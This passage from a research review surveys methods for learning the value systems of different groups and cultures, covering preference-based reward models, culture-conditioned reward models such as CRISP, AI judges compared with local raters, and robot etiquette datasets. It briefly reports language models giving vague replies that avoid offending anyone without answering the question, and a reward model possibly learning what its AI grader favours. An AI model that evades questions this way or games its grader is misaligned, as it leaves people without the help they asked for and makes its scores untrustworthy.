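*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt et al., 2025) proposed a method that does not use this judge and learns several value systems. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew et al., 2026) extended the method from single choices to behaviour over time.

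Each person compares options by each value separately and then overall. A rater who sees two ways of paying the bakers Anna and Ben would say which is more equal, which better rewards work, and which is better all things considered. The software uses everybody's answers about equality and reward for work to fit one shared grounding, and the overall answers to find each group's weights. If G_v(x) is option x's score on value v, its score for group k is:

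$$A_k(x) = \sum_v w_{k,v}\, G_v(x)$$

The weights are positive and add up to 1. For behaviour over time, each G_v is a sum of rewards for single steps, so like any additive reward, it has trouble representing equal shares.

To find the groups, the software starts with a rough grounding and several sets of weights. It assigns each person to the weights that best predict her overall answers, adjusts the weights and the grounding to fit everyone's answers better, and repeats both steps. Occasionally it adds or removes a group at random, in case it has settled on a poor solution. The groups are therefore based on people's answers, not their nationality or ethnicity, which explained little of the variation in the ultimatum games.

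The researchers judge the result by three measures. Let d_j be the share of person j's pairs that two rankings order differently, and let n be the number of people.

$$\text{coherence}(v) = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_j d_j(\text{shared ranking by } v,\ j\text{'s ranking by } v)$$

$$\text{representativeness} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_j d_j(\text{ranking of } j\text{'s group},\ j\text{'s overall ranking})$$

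$$\text{conciseness} = \min_{k \neq l}\, d(\text{ranking of group } k,\ \text{ranking of group } l)$$

*Coherence* measures how much people agree with the shared meaning of a value. *Representativeness* measures how well each person's group predicts her overall choices. *Conciseness* is the share of pairs on which the two most similar groups disagree, so it is low if two groups are nearly identical. More groups usually raise representativeness and lower conciseness. The 2025 study balanced the two by maximising conciseness divided by (1 − representativeness).

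The software has to fit the grounding and the weights together, because the answers about each value give only an order, which many different scores can match. Suppose a rater likes a five–five split best, then eight–two, and likes a seven–three compromise least. Five–five scores 1 for equality and 0 for reward for work, and eight–two scores the reverse. If the compromise scores 0.3 on both, weights of 0.6 for equality and 0.4 for reward give totals of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, which match her ranking. If it scores 0.3 for equality and 0.7 for reward, its total can never fall below both of the others, so no weights can produce her ranking. Both sets of scores match her answers about each value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use an abstract version of this example to show why learning the grounding first can go wrong.

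In the 2026 version, a single neural network takes the weights as an input, and entering a group's weights produces that group's policy. People compare new trajectories from the network while it trains, as in Christiano and colleagues' loop.

### Three kinds of train passenger

The 2025 study used real choices by 388 people in Switzerland, who each chose between two train routes nine times. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and time between trains. The researchers assumed that three values guided the choices: time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort.

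The researchers supplied the value comparisons without asking the passengers. They counted the faster route as more time-efficient, the cheaper one as more cost-efficient, and a route with fewer changes and more frequent trains as more comfortable. The shared grounding reached a perfect coherence of 1, but this only shows that the software reproduced the researchers' definitions, and passengers might have disagreed about comfort.

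With one set of weights for everybody, the model matched 80.7% of the average person's choices. It put nearly all the weight on comfort, but this may reveal little about what passengers wanted. In 28% of the pairs, one route had fewer changes and the other had more frequent trains. The researchers did not specify which route was more comfortable, so the software could use whichever answer best predicted the passengers' choices.

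Two groups matched 81.5% of choices and gave the best balance between representativeness and conciseness, but the researchers preferred three groups, which matched 84.5%. The table shows averages over ten runs.

| Group | People | Weight on time | Weight on cost | Weight on comfort | Choices matched | Business trips | Shopping trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 86.5% | 6% | 9% |
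| Time | 88 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 79.7% | 23% | 3% |
| Cost | 38 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 81.6% | 3% | 16% |

Business travellers were concentrated in the time group even though the software had no information about each trip's purpose, which suggests that the groups reflect something real. But they may be groups of trips rather than of people. The same woman might belong to the time group when travelling to a meeting and to the cost group when going shopping. Each passenger had the same purpose in all nine choices, so the data cannot show whether people switch groups when their purpose changes.

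The cost group also had lower incomes and fewer cars than average. Someone who takes the cheap train because she is short of money may care as much about comfort as a richer passenger does. If a policy learned from such choices decided what service people receive, it could give poor passengers worse trains on the grounds that this respects their values.

As a baseline, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues fitted one ordinary reward model to everyone's choices without using values. It matched 96.4% of them, far more than the three groups' value systems did. The researchers conclude that weighted sums of simple values do not fully explain people's choices, and that their method gives up some accuracy to make the reasons behind a prediction visible. The gap may be partly misleading, because the figures seem to describe the same choices that the models were fitted to. A flexible model could have memorised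 some of the answers, since each passenger judged different pairs.

### Simulated firefighters and drivers

The 2026 study tested the full method, including the policies, on simulated people. In one environment, 15 simulated people with five value systems weighed following correct firefighting procedure against saving lives at any cost. In the other, 28 simulated people with 14 value systems weighed how much a car should prioritize reaching its destination, respecting pedestrians and avoiding bumps.

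For the firefighters, the software usually found four groups, which matched 96.8% of the overall comparisons held back for testing. For the car, it found between four and six groups and matched 90.8%. An older method that learns several objectives without grouping people matched 92.2% for the firefighters and 89.0% for the car. Coherence ranged from 75% to 97% across the five values. On average, 47% of the firefighter groups' policies struck an exactly optimal balance between the two values, and most of the others came close. In some runs, two groups with different preferences got the same policy.

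The number of questions would be a serious problem with real people. According to the published settings, the software consulted 11 of the 15 simulated firefighters every 500 steps and showed each of them 300 pairs. Over 200,000 steps, each firefighter saw about 88,000 pairs on average. Every pair needs three answers, one for each value and one overall, so at four seconds per answer a real person would need about 290 hours. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that real applications will need fewer questions.

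### When people mean different things by "fair"

The method assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means and differ mainly in how much it matters to them. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give medicine as an example of a field with such a consensus. They also argue that without a common meaning, nobody could compare one group's weights with another's. The assumption is reasonable for travel time, which a clock can measure, but much harder to justify for fairness, because people often disagree about what fairness means.

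Suppose 100 villagers compare two ways to split pay between Anna and Ben, judging each by two values, fairness and output. Sixty think a five–five split is fairer and prefer it overall. The other forty think eight–two is fairer, because Anna baked most of the bread, and prefer that overall. Everyone agrees that eight–two encourages more baking.

A shared grounding has to rank one division as fairer, and it will use the sixty's ranking. The software can then explain the forty's overall choice only by giving them a high weight on output. It will describe them as caring little about fairness, when they have a different idea of it. It may also train the wrong policy for them. If Anna would bake even more for all ten coins, a policy trained to increase output might leave Ben with nothing, which the forty would consider unfair.

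Low coherence can warn of this kind of disagreement. On this pair, coherence would be only 60% if the villagers themselves answered the question about fairness. In the train study, coherence could not have revealed such a disagreement because the researchers supplied the answers about values.

One remedy is to replace the word "fairness" with more specific values. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) treats equality and proportionality as separate moral dimensions, following a psychological questionnaire tested in 25 present-day populations. The forty villagers would then put more weight on proportionality. But people may still disagree about what pay should be proportional to, since Ben may have worked as many hours as Anna but with a worse oven.

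Another remedy is to give each group its own grounding. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues leave this to future work, and in their earlier study they accept that the assumption of a shared meaning may fail in multicultural societies. Separate groundings would represent the forty correctly, but a weight of 0.7 on fairness would no longer mean the same thing in both groups.

Even when the values have a shared meaning, the estimated weights can be misleading. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, simulated drivers on a road network modelled on Shanghai's. One driver gave no weight to sustainability, 0.33 to comfort and 0.67 to efficiency. The software estimated these weights as 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45 respectively, yet its estimates predicted 95% of the driver's preferences. Fast roads tended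 to save fuel, so very different weights on efficiency and sustainability led to nearly the same choices. As with the admissions board that Blandin and Kash imagined, the error would matter once the policy was applied to a case in which the values conflict.

A group's weights are also the same in every situation. The researchers suggest that future versions could let the weights vary, so that a driver might favour efficiency in general but sustainability in densely populated areas. Representing people who share windfalls equally but let workers keep their wages would also require weights that vary by situation.

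### Personal weights

Developers of language models have taken a related approach without naming any values. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, describe every person's reward as a mixture of a few shared functions:

$$r_i(x) = w_{i,1}R_1(x) + w_{i,2}R_2(x) + \dots + w_{i,B}R_B(x)$$

R₁ to R_B are the same for everyone, and only the weights are specific to person i. Such models are called *low-rank* because they use a few shared functions instead of a separate reward model for each person. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use a formula of the same form, but here raters give only their overall preferences, and the software finds the functions that best explain them. Nobody has to belong to a group, so a villager halfway between two groups can have weights halfway between theirs. Bose and colleagues argue that sorting people by demographics or personality overlooks the differences within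 each category.

The drawback is that the functions are unlabelled. One might represent equality, or a mix of equality, politeness and short sentences. A villager who wanted to dispute her weights would first have to work out what each function represents.

Newcomers benefit most from this design. The software keeps the shared functions fixed and fits only the new person's weights by ordinary logistic regression. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) reports adapting a model to a new user with a few dozen ranked pairs. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) chooses each question based on the uncertainty of the current estimate, so the newcomer has fewer to answer. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) applies the same division inside the reward model, multiplying a matrix that everyone shares by a smaller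 one for each person.

A few answers are enough only if the shared functions already cover what the newcomer cares about. Suppose engineers learned the functions in a community where everyone likes receiving more, so every function rises with the recipient's share. Bose and colleagues do not allow negative weights, so every mixture of the functions rises too. No mixture can then represent a newcomer who, like some of the Gnau, would refuse an offer of more than half, however many questions she answers. Freedman allows negative weights, which helps represent people who want the opposite of what others want, but not people who judge by something the functions leave out.

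### A jury that changes over time

Freedman, who also led the kidney-exchange study, combines personal weights with a vote. Software first learns the shared functions and each person's weights. For each decision, a language model proposes several options, a jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. As values change, researchers recruit new people, fit their weights and add their models to the pool of jurors, without relearning the shared functions.

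Freedman tested this on simulated jurors from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, choosing their values by hand. Most of the 16th-century jurors, for example, put a negative weight on equality and a high one on authority. In the illustrated examples, the software estimated a juror's weights from 20 comparisons. The estimated models ordered pairs of options the same way as the jurors' true values 86% to 91% of the time, depending on the century.

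Juries of 30 then voted on three questions, about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. When all the jurors came from one century, four voting rules agreed on the most frequent winner in seven of nine cases. With jurors from all three centuries, they agreed on only one question out of three. When mixed juries voted on gender equality, one answer won most often under plurality and instant-runoff voting, and another under the Borda count and Copeland's rule. Three questions and invented jurors cannot establish a general pattern, but the result fits the expectation that the voting rule matters more when voters disagree more.

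Freedman also calculated how far a jury can lag behind the population. Suppose that the population's values move by at most δ between rounds of recruitment, and that the jury includes everyone recruited in the last ω rounds. The error from outdated jurors is then at most:

$$\frac{(\omega - 1)\,\delta}{2}$$

With five rounds, this is 2δ. Keeping more rounds reduces sampling error by making the jury larger, but it also means relying on older rounds. Errors in estimating each juror's weights add to the total error. The calculation measures values only by their weights on the original functions. If people began to care about something those functions ignore, such as the interests of future generations, the bound would not include the resulting error.

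### How small groups disappear

A group can be too small to get its own policy even if its members agree completely. Suppose two large groups disagree with each other on 40% of pairs, and a third group, with 5% of the population, disagrees with the closer of the two on 20% of pairs. Suppose also that the weights for each person's own group would match 90% of that person's answers. The closer large group's weights would then match only 70% of the small group's answers.

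With three groups, representativeness is 0.90 and conciseness is 0.20, so the 2025 formula gives a score of 0.20/0.10 = 2. Merging the small group with its neighbour lowers representativeness only to 0.89 and raises conciseness to 0.40, for a score of 0.40/0.11, or about 3.6. The score rises this much even though the merger triples the errors for the small group. The merger also scores higher under the 2026 study's formula, which puts more emphasis on representativeness. If the small group disagreed with both of the others on 40% of pairs, keeping it separate would score higher under either formula.

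The 2026 software also merges any two groups whose weights differ by less than 0.05 on every value, moving everyone into the larger group. This removes duplicates, but a small difference in weights may change the outcome when a policy decides who gets a scarce good. Designers could instead report the worst-served group's figure next to the average, or set a minimum representativeness for every group.

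Personal weights avoid mergers, but small groups still have little influence on the shared functions. Bose and colleagues' method counts each person equally when learning these functions, so a consideration that matters to 5% of people affects about 5% of the total penalty. The method may therefore not devote any of its few functions to that consideration.

### Whose policy applies when groups meet?

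Separate policies work well if each decision affects only one group. If a village prefers equal shares, its robot can divide the harvest equally, while a neighbouring village's robot follows another rule. But people with different norms often share a workplace or a street. In the Ecuadorian settlement where Achuar and Quichua people live together, a robot might have to divide money between a member of each group.

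The robot could follow the norm of the person who provided the money, the person who receives it, or the robot's owner. Each choice favours somebody. If the recipient's norm decides, two people who did the same work may receive different amounts, which violates the principle of treating similar people alike. People would also have a reason to answer the comparisons as members of whichever group gets the larger share.

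A vote like Freedman's at least makes the decision visible, whereas a pooled reward model applies the Borda count without anyone having chosen it. Someone still has to select the jurors and the voting rule. Freedman drew equal numbers of jurors at random from each century, and notes that the operators of a real system could adjust the jury's composition, the options and the voting rule. An operator with a stake in the outcome could adjust these to get the result it wanted.

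Communities often have customs for such meetings, such as expecting visitors to follow the local rule or letting the host decide. Software could in principle learn these customs from comparisons too, but raters would have to judge cases involving people from different groups. Neither Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues nor Freedman included such cases in their experiments.

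## Reward models that take culture and situation into account

Developers do not need a separate policy for each group. They can train one reward model that reads the name of a culture and a description of the situation along with the behaviour it scores. If c is the culture and s the situation, the Bradley–Terry formula becomes:

$$P(A \succ B \mid c, s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(c,s,A)-r(c,s,B))}}$$

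A reward model that takes culture and situation into account can give the same action different scores in different places and circumstances. Suppose that people in one town choose an equal split of ten dollars over a seven–three split 90% of the time when the money is a windfall, but only 10% of the time when it is wages. If half of the questions concern wages, a reward model that is given only the two splits predicts that people will choose the equal split 50% of the time, so it scores the two equally. A model that is also given the source of the money scores the equal split 2.2 points higher for windfalls and 2.2 points lower for wages. Even a model that is given both culture and situation has no other information about the rater.

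So far, researchers have developed this approach for language models rather than physical robots, and for etiquette more than for fairness.

### Scenarios that leave the norm unstated

In *CRISP*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a reward model of this kind for advice about social situations. They started with 1,636 norms, each a sentence about one culture, from three existing collections. One collection already stated its norms, but the other two consisted of quiz questions, so a language model wrote each of their norms from a question and its correct answer.

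For each norm, language models created up to three settings with different times, places and relationships, and turned each into a short story that ends with a practical question. The story has to make the norm relevant without stating it, so the reader has to infer it. In one story, colleagues at a German workplace give a departing employee a farewell present, and the norm is to open a present on receiving it.

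To check a scenario, one copy of the model GPT-5.5 answered it without seeing the norm. A second copy, which had the norm, checked whether the first had inferred it from clues in the story and proposed an appropriate action. It also checked whether the story gave the norm away. The software rewrote scenarios that failed and discarded those that still failed after five rounds. Because the rewriting could add clues until GPT-5.5 found the norm, the scenarios may be easier to interpret than real situations. The final dataset has 4,192 scenarios from 19 cultures, including 222 that the researchers set aside as a test called NormCompass.

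The training comparisons came from an AI grader, GPT-5.6 Sol, rather than human raters. Ten language models answered the scenarios, and the researchers added answers that models had deliberately written to be better or worse. The grader was given the norm and graded each answer from 1 (clearly inappropriate) to 5 (fully appropriate). An answer too vague to settle the matter could get at most 3, and advice to check local customs did not count as a solution. The software then paired answers to the same scenario that had different grades, counted the higher-graded answer as the winner, and kept at most eight pairs per scenario. The researchers fitted the Bradley–Terry model to these pairs. The resulting reward model takes the culture, scenario, question and answer as input, but not the norm.

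To test the grader, two people graded 100 of the answers. The grader agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.732 between the grader and the two people and 0.700 between the two people. But like the grader, they were shown the norm, so the result shows that the grader can tell whether an answer follows a stated norm, not whether people in Germany or Thailand accept that norm.

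### A general reward model that made answers worse

A simple way to use a reward model is *best-of-N* selection, in which a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. Yuan and colleagues compared their reward models with seven general ones on two tests. On NormCompass, the same grader produced the training pairs and graded the chosen answers, so CRISP may have gained partly because it learned what that grader tends to score highly.

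The other test, *CultureForest* (2026), comes from some of the same researchers but uses a different grader, a small model trained partly on human labels. Each question involves three norms. An answer earns 1 point for satisfying a norm, loses 1 point for violating it, and loses half a point for doing neither. Norms that people may sometimes break count half as much as strict ones. The final score runs from −100 to 100.

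| How the answer was chosen from 16 | NormCompass | CultureForest |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.60 | 56.9 |
| General reward model, 4 billion parameters | 3.71 | 55.4 |
| General reward model, 70 billion parameters | 3.83 | 55.4 |
| CRISP, 0.6 billion parameters | 3.87 | 58.9 |
| CRISP, 4 billion parameters | 3.92 | 60.2 |

CRISP beat a general model with more than 17 times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). On CultureForest, all seven general reward models did worse than random choice. Each also did worse when choosing from 16 answers than from eight, which suggests that they favoured something that conflicted with the local norms.

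The difference was larger when the researchers used the reward models for training. Qwen3-4B, a small language model, scored 56.2 on CultureForest before this training. Training with a general reward model lowered its score to 24.0, while training with CRISP raised it to 57.6. If the answers almost never violated a norm, as is usual on this test, the score is about 150p − 50, where p is the share of norms satisfied. The general reward model would then have lowered that share from about 71% to 49%, and CRISP would have raised it to 72%. Badly formatted answers do not explain the fall, because excluding them raised the general reward model's result only to 24.3.

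Yet the same general reward model raised Qwen3-4B's NormCompass score from 3.27 to 3.52. The two tests give different results on whether it did harm, which is a reason not to rely on either alone. CRISP raised the NormCompass score further, to 3.69, but its benefit on CultureForest depended on the language model. A larger version of Qwen3 did not improve on CultureForest, while a weaker model's score rose from 39.9 to 51.8.

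### Knowing a norm and noticing that it applies

The Orma saw at once that the public goods game resembled a harambee. A player who knew the rules of the harambee but missed the resemblance would have had no reason to apply them. Similarly, a language model can know a norm but fail to recognize a situation where it applies.

*CultureForest* tested 14 leading models, and all of them picked the right action from four options more than 90% of the time. When they had to judge each action separately as appropriate or not, the best model got all four right on only 53% of questions. Part of this drop comes from requiring four correct judgements instead of one. A model that judged each action correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others, would get all four right 52% of the time. But multiple choice also makes the task easier by showing the models which actions to compare.

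When given no options, leading models violated fewer than 1% of the norms, but neither followed nor broke between 26% and 47% of them. They were vaguer about strict norms than about flexible ones. Vague replies avoid offence but often don't answer the question. For example, a chatbot that tells a manager to divide a bonus in "a way that feels right to everyone" breaks no norm, but doesn't help the manager decide how to divide it.

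To separate knowledge of norms from its use, the researchers counted a norm as known if a model labelled it true and its opposite false. Models were more accurate on questions where most of the norms were known. But GPT-5.2 had the highest accuracy of the leading models despite having the fewest known norms, so it must have used those norms or clues in the question better. Adding the three relevant norms to the question improved every leading model's accuracy by a similar amount and did not change their ranking.

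Yuan and colleagues tried to train the model directly to notice the relevant norm. They used a second model to estimate the probability that the explanation given with each answer had identified that norm, and added a fraction of this probability to the reward. This raised Qwen3-4B's CultureForest score from 57.6 to 60.3. Without the extra reward, CRISP improved answers most where the untrained model had missed the norm, but made them worse where the untrained model had already identified it clearly. The extra reward reduced this decline.

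The researchers also used GPT-5.6 Sol to write and filter sets of three equally polite answers: one that followed the norm, one too vague to follow it, and one that did the opposite. General reward models were good at preferring the answer that followed the norm to the vague one, but much less reliable at preferring it to the opposite one. In the German farewell, they favoured thanking everyone warmly and opening the present later in private, whereas CRISP favoured opening it in front of the group. Using GPT-5.6 Sol to produce the answers again gives an advantage to a reward model trained on its grades.

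Reward models can recognise some unstated norms without special training. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested five leading reward models on pairs of short English stories in which someone follows or breaks an everyday norm. Without being told the norm, the models preferred the version that followed it in 88% to 95% of pairs. The 70-billion-parameter model from the table above scored 90% on this test but did worse than chance on CultureForest. It may recognise norms that are common in English text and miss those of other places. The English stories were also easier because they described the consequences of each action.

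### Cultural awareness and bias

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a benchmark that measures how much general reward models know about culture. Its 8,576 questions cover everyday knowledge, values, safety and idioms in ten cultures, each in the local language. A reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%. The best model scored 76.5%. Seven of the top ten were ordinary language models asked to judge the answers, and the best model that only outputs a score came fifth, at 73.0%.

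Reward models did best on safety and worst on values, where their results also varied most between cultures. CARB's questions about values come from the World Values Survey. People in the same country give many different answers to such questions, so a test that allows only one winning answer suits them poorly.

CARB scores predicted how useful a reward model would be. Zhang and colleagues trained a language model with each of 17 reward models and tested the trained models on cultural tasks. CARB scores accounted for more than 60% of the variation in their performance, compared with less than 10% for a general benchmark translated into many languages.

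The researchers also altered answers, either by changing a central cultural fact but keeping the culture's name, or by keeping the fact but removing the name, switching the language or rewording the sentence. The best reward models' scores changed mainly when the fact did. Weaker models' scores changed more with the name, language or wording, so training with them could teach a chatbot to mention a culture often without getting its customs right.

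As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues trained language models to write criteria suited to the culture before judging. On the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese questions, this raised one small model's score from 62.6% to 78.8%.

It is hard to use cultural information well while also avoiding stereotypes. Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested 27 reward models, including some language models trained directly on comparisons, and found that models with high scores on a standard benchmark could still be biased. Better-ranked models tended to avoid stereotypes about race and religion more often, but not stereotypes about gender. Overall averages can hide these differences. One popular reward model chose the stereotypical sentence in 51% of all pairs, which looks neutral, but it chose the stereotype in 64% of the pairs about gender and the opposite in 57% of those about race.

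Another model avoided stereotypes so strongly that it preferred an irrelevant sentence to a relevant but stereotypical one in 56% of pairs, though a clearer instruction largely removed this tendency. A reward model with the same tendency might reject a correct statement about a local custom because the statement generalises about a group. CRISP rewards a system for using the name of a culture, while a stereotype test rewards it for ignoring group membership. To do well on both, a reward model has to distinguish what people in a place expect of one another from what outsiders assume about them.

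### AI judges in place of local raters

CRISP depends on an AI grader, so it matters whether AI judges can stand in for people from different cultures. *CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026) compared four AI judges with 60 people from 12 countries. The participants read short conversations and decided whether a chatbot had shown a fault such as political bias or stereotyping. The study covered 11 questions of interpretation, such as whether presenting both sides of an issue always makes a reply balanced. The majority answer was the same in all 12 countries for only one of these questions.

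The two best judges agreed fairly well with each country's majority, scoring 0.63 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But their verdicts varied less between countries than people's did. The evidence for national differences is limited because each country had only five participants. Each country also had its own localised conversations, so some of the variation may come from the conversations rather than the people reading them.

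Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Jury Duty*, avoided the second problem by showing everyone the same pictures. Five American and five mainland Chinese annotators, all familiar with both cultures, rated 626 images of food, clothing and buildings from 1 to 5. Agreement was high within each group, but the two groups' average ratings had a correlation of −0.12. Americans, for example, associate convenience-store food with low quality, while Chinese people associate it with fresh, reliable meals. The researchers deliberately included pictures likely to divide the groups, so the correlation does not measure how much Americans and Chinese people disagree in general.

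Six AI judges then rated the same pictures. On Chinese images, their ratings differed from the American ratings by 1.83 points on average and from the Chinese ratings by 0.94, partly because they rarely gave a 1 or a 2, even where Americans did. When the groups disagreed about a picture, a judge that avoids low ratings will tend to be closer to the more lenient group, which here was usually the Chinese one. If one community condemns keeping seven dollars out of ten and another tolerates it, such a judge would favour the tolerant community's norm, even though nobody chose it.

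Instructions to answer as an American helped only partly. On Chinese images, five of the six judges were still closer to the Chinese ratings. Showing them five rated examples moved them slightly further from the American ratings, even when Americans had supplied the examples. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a judge's agreement with each group separately, because a single figure for agreement with "humans" depends on which humans the researchers asked.

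### What a country label leaves out

Even a judge that matched the majority view in every country would misrepresent many people in those countries. In CuBEs, agreement between participants from the same country averaged only 0.28 on the same scale as before, ranging from 0.10 in France to 0.54 in Nigeria. With so little agreement, the majority view of five French participants depends partly on who took part. The AI judges also matched the majority best in countries where participants agreed most, so some of the judges' apparent errors elsewhere may reflect real disagreement among participants. Offers in the ultimatum games also varied widely within societies.

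Training on real people's comparisons does not remove the problem. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) describes reward models trained separately for seven countries on the PRISM ratings of chatbot replies. A general reward model predicted 58.6% of the choices made by raters in these countries. Ordinary training on each country's answers raised this to 62.1%, and the paper's own method raised it to 63.4%. Starting from a newer general model, the best method raised accuracy only from 62.6% to 63.0%. Knowing a rater's country therefore helped little, at least for conversations in English.

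Their method also gives less weight to answers that the general reward model strongly contradicts. In its basic form, the weight is:

$$W = \min\left(1,\; e^{\,r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})}\right)$$

Here r is the general model's score. If it is 1 point higher for the reply that the rater rejected, her answer counts for 0.37 of a normal one, and if it is 3 points higher, her answer counts for 0.05. Oh and colleagues want to limit the influence of errors and extreme views, but the formula cannot distinguish an error from a firm local norm. A general reward model would probably favour very generous gifts, so answers from the Gnau, who often refuse such gifts, might hardly count.

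CRISP reduces disagreement within a country even further. Its grader judges every answer against the written norm. If it grades consistently, it always prefers the approved action, and the data omit the views of people who reject the norm, as they would under Krupka and Weber's matching bonus. The model then applies a custom that most people follow to everybody from that country.

Language models may already contain such generalisations. *From Anger to Joy* (2025) assigned personas of 110 nationalities to four models and had them predict which emotion a situation would cause. The differences between nationalities exaggerated cultural norms, and the predictions often did not match the emotions that people reported, especially negative ones such as anger.

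*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) uses the European Social Survey to examine what a country's name adds when a language model imitates survey participants. If the model used the name to draw on detailed knowledge, adding more facts about a person should keep improving the match with the survey, whereas a single assumption about the country would produce one large change when the name was added and little improvement from further facts. The study found that the models relied on assumptions about countries.

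Finer labels could help with some of this. Yuan and colleagues' data contain labels for Hong Kong, Zulu and African American culture, but their total of 19 cultures counts these under China, South Africa and the United States. Even a finer label covers people who disagree, and someone has to decide which label applies to a person who belongs to several communities. Yuan and colleagues also warn against using the dataset or the reward models to predict how individuals will behave from their cultural identity.

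A system could instead treat the label as a first guess and revise it as the person answers questions, as the methods for finding groups from people's own answers do. Suppose that 73% of a country's people favour equal splits, 27% favour seven–three, and people choose their favoured split 95% of the time. The chance that a new user from that country favours equal splits is 73% before she answers anything, and it falls to 12% if she then chooses seven–three once.

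## Robots that adjust to the person and the place

A robot that shares a room with people has to decide when to vacuum, offer food or start a conversation. A household robot can learn from the people it lives with and can see the room they are in, whereas culture-conditioned language models start with the name of a country. To adapt robots in this way, researchers have mostly used ratings and written rules instead of pairwise comparisons like those in Christiano and colleagues' training loop. They have also studied comfort and politeness far more than fairness.

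### Rating actions in a living room

Tjomsland, Kalkan and Gunes (2020) introduced MANNERS-DB, an early dataset of rated robot actions, in *Mind Your Manners!*. They generated pictures of a simulated living room and varied where people stood, which way they faced, and whether there were children, pets or music. Crowdworkers rated actions such as vacuuming or carrying warm food from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), with about 15 opinions per scene. The crowdworkers rated vacuuming and carrying large objects as less appropriate close to people, and starting a conversation as more appropriate when the robot was near people and facing them. Unlike pairwise comparisons, these ratings show which actions the robot should avoid altogether.

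The researchers judged the ratings reliable because Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency, was 0.885 for one set of actions and 0.851 for the other. But alpha rises with the number of raters. With 15 raters, an alpha of 0.885 requires an average correlation of only about 0.34 between pairs of raters. The average rating can therefore be stable even if individual raters often disagree.

Many later systems learn only the average. In *Mind the Context*, Karpinski, Dogan and colleagues (2026) averaged about three ratings per picture to get one target score for each action. Three raters who each give 4 therefore produce the same target as three who give 5, 5 and 2.

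Their study concerns the place rather than the person. A crowd in a living room may be having a party, where serving food is welcome, while a similar crowd in a meeting room may be working. The data contain 1,000 pictures of a home and 1,000 of five office spaces. The software makes two copies of each picture, one with the people hidden and one with only the people visible, and a separate network processes each copy. Training on new rooms also includes stored examples from earlier ones so that the software retains what it learned from them.

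Its predictions had a correlation of 0.55 with the average ratings and a typical error of 0.78 points. Hiding parts of the picture helped little, since a single network given whole pictures had a correlation of 0.53 and an error of 0.79. The researchers also tested three small vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input, without training them on the ratings. Their errors were only slightly larger, at 0.84 to 0.86, but their correlations ranged from −0.16 to 0.22. A model can keep its error fairly low by predicting ratings near the middle of the scale, even if it cannot identify which actions people approve of.

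A robot adjusting to a place needs to account for more than the physical layout. *The Social Context of Human-Robot Interactions* (Thompson, Candon and Vázquez, 2025) examined 58 robotics papers that made substantial use of the term "social context" and found that only four defined it. Two of those definitions covered only how people and robots were positioned or moving. A robot that used only this information could keep a polite distance from two people without taking into account that one was the other's boss, or that they expected to be left alone.

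### Predicting one person's rating

Ozbey, Doğan and colleagues (2026), in *StARS*, keep each rater's answers separate. They borrow a method from recommender systems, the software that suggests films based on the ratings of people with similar tastes. Here raters take the place of viewers and scenes take the place of films. The predicted rating that person u gives to action a in scene i is:

$$\hat{y}_{u,i,a} = \big(p_u \odot (q_i + h_i) + h_i\big)^{\top} r_a + b_u + b_i + b$$

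Each of p, q, h and r is a short list of numbers. The software learns p from the person's ratings, q from everyone's ratings of the scene, and r from all the ratings of the action. A neural network calculates h from details of the scene, such as how far away people are. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry, and the product with r weights each entry of the result by the matching entry of r and adds them up. The b terms adjust for generous raters, for scenes that get high ratings in general, and for the overall average.

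To simplify, suppose each list has one entry. h is 1 because a child is close to the robot, and q is 0. For carrying hot food, r is −1, and the b terms add up to 4. If someone worries a lot about children, her p might be 1, which gives a predicted rating of (1 + 1) × (−1) + 4 = 2. For someone less worried, with a p of −0.5, the prediction is 3.5. p resembles the personal weights in Bose and colleagues' method, but the software fits it to ratings instead of comparisons.

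The researchers used MannersDB+, which extends the living-room data to three robots and nine actions. It contains 9,238 annotations by 444 people, or about 21 scenes per person and three people per scene. *GRACE* (2024), an earlier system that used the raters' written explanations, instead gives 9,238 as the number of people. The researchers trained five kinds of network on the scenes alone, then added the personal terms to each. The best network's typical error on held-out ratings fell from 1.26 to 1.09 points, and its correlation with them rose from 0.31 to 0.57. It therefore explained about a third of the variation in ratings with the personal terms, compared with a tenth without them.

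In SocNav1, 12 people rated how suitably a robot moved around others. Adding personal terms raised the best correlation only from 0.92 to 0.94, because the scene already explained most of those ratings.

Part of the larger gain may come from modelling how generously each person rates, rather than which actions they prefer. The term b_u raises or lowers all of a person's predicted ratings equally. It improves the predictions for someone who gives everything low marks, but it doesn't change the order in which the robot would rank the actions for her. Ozbey and colleagues did not report how well the b terms predict ratings without the rest of the model. They also split the data by rating, not by person, so the test raters had usually contributed to the training data too. A new visitor would have to supply some ratings, or at least react to the robot, before it could predict her views.

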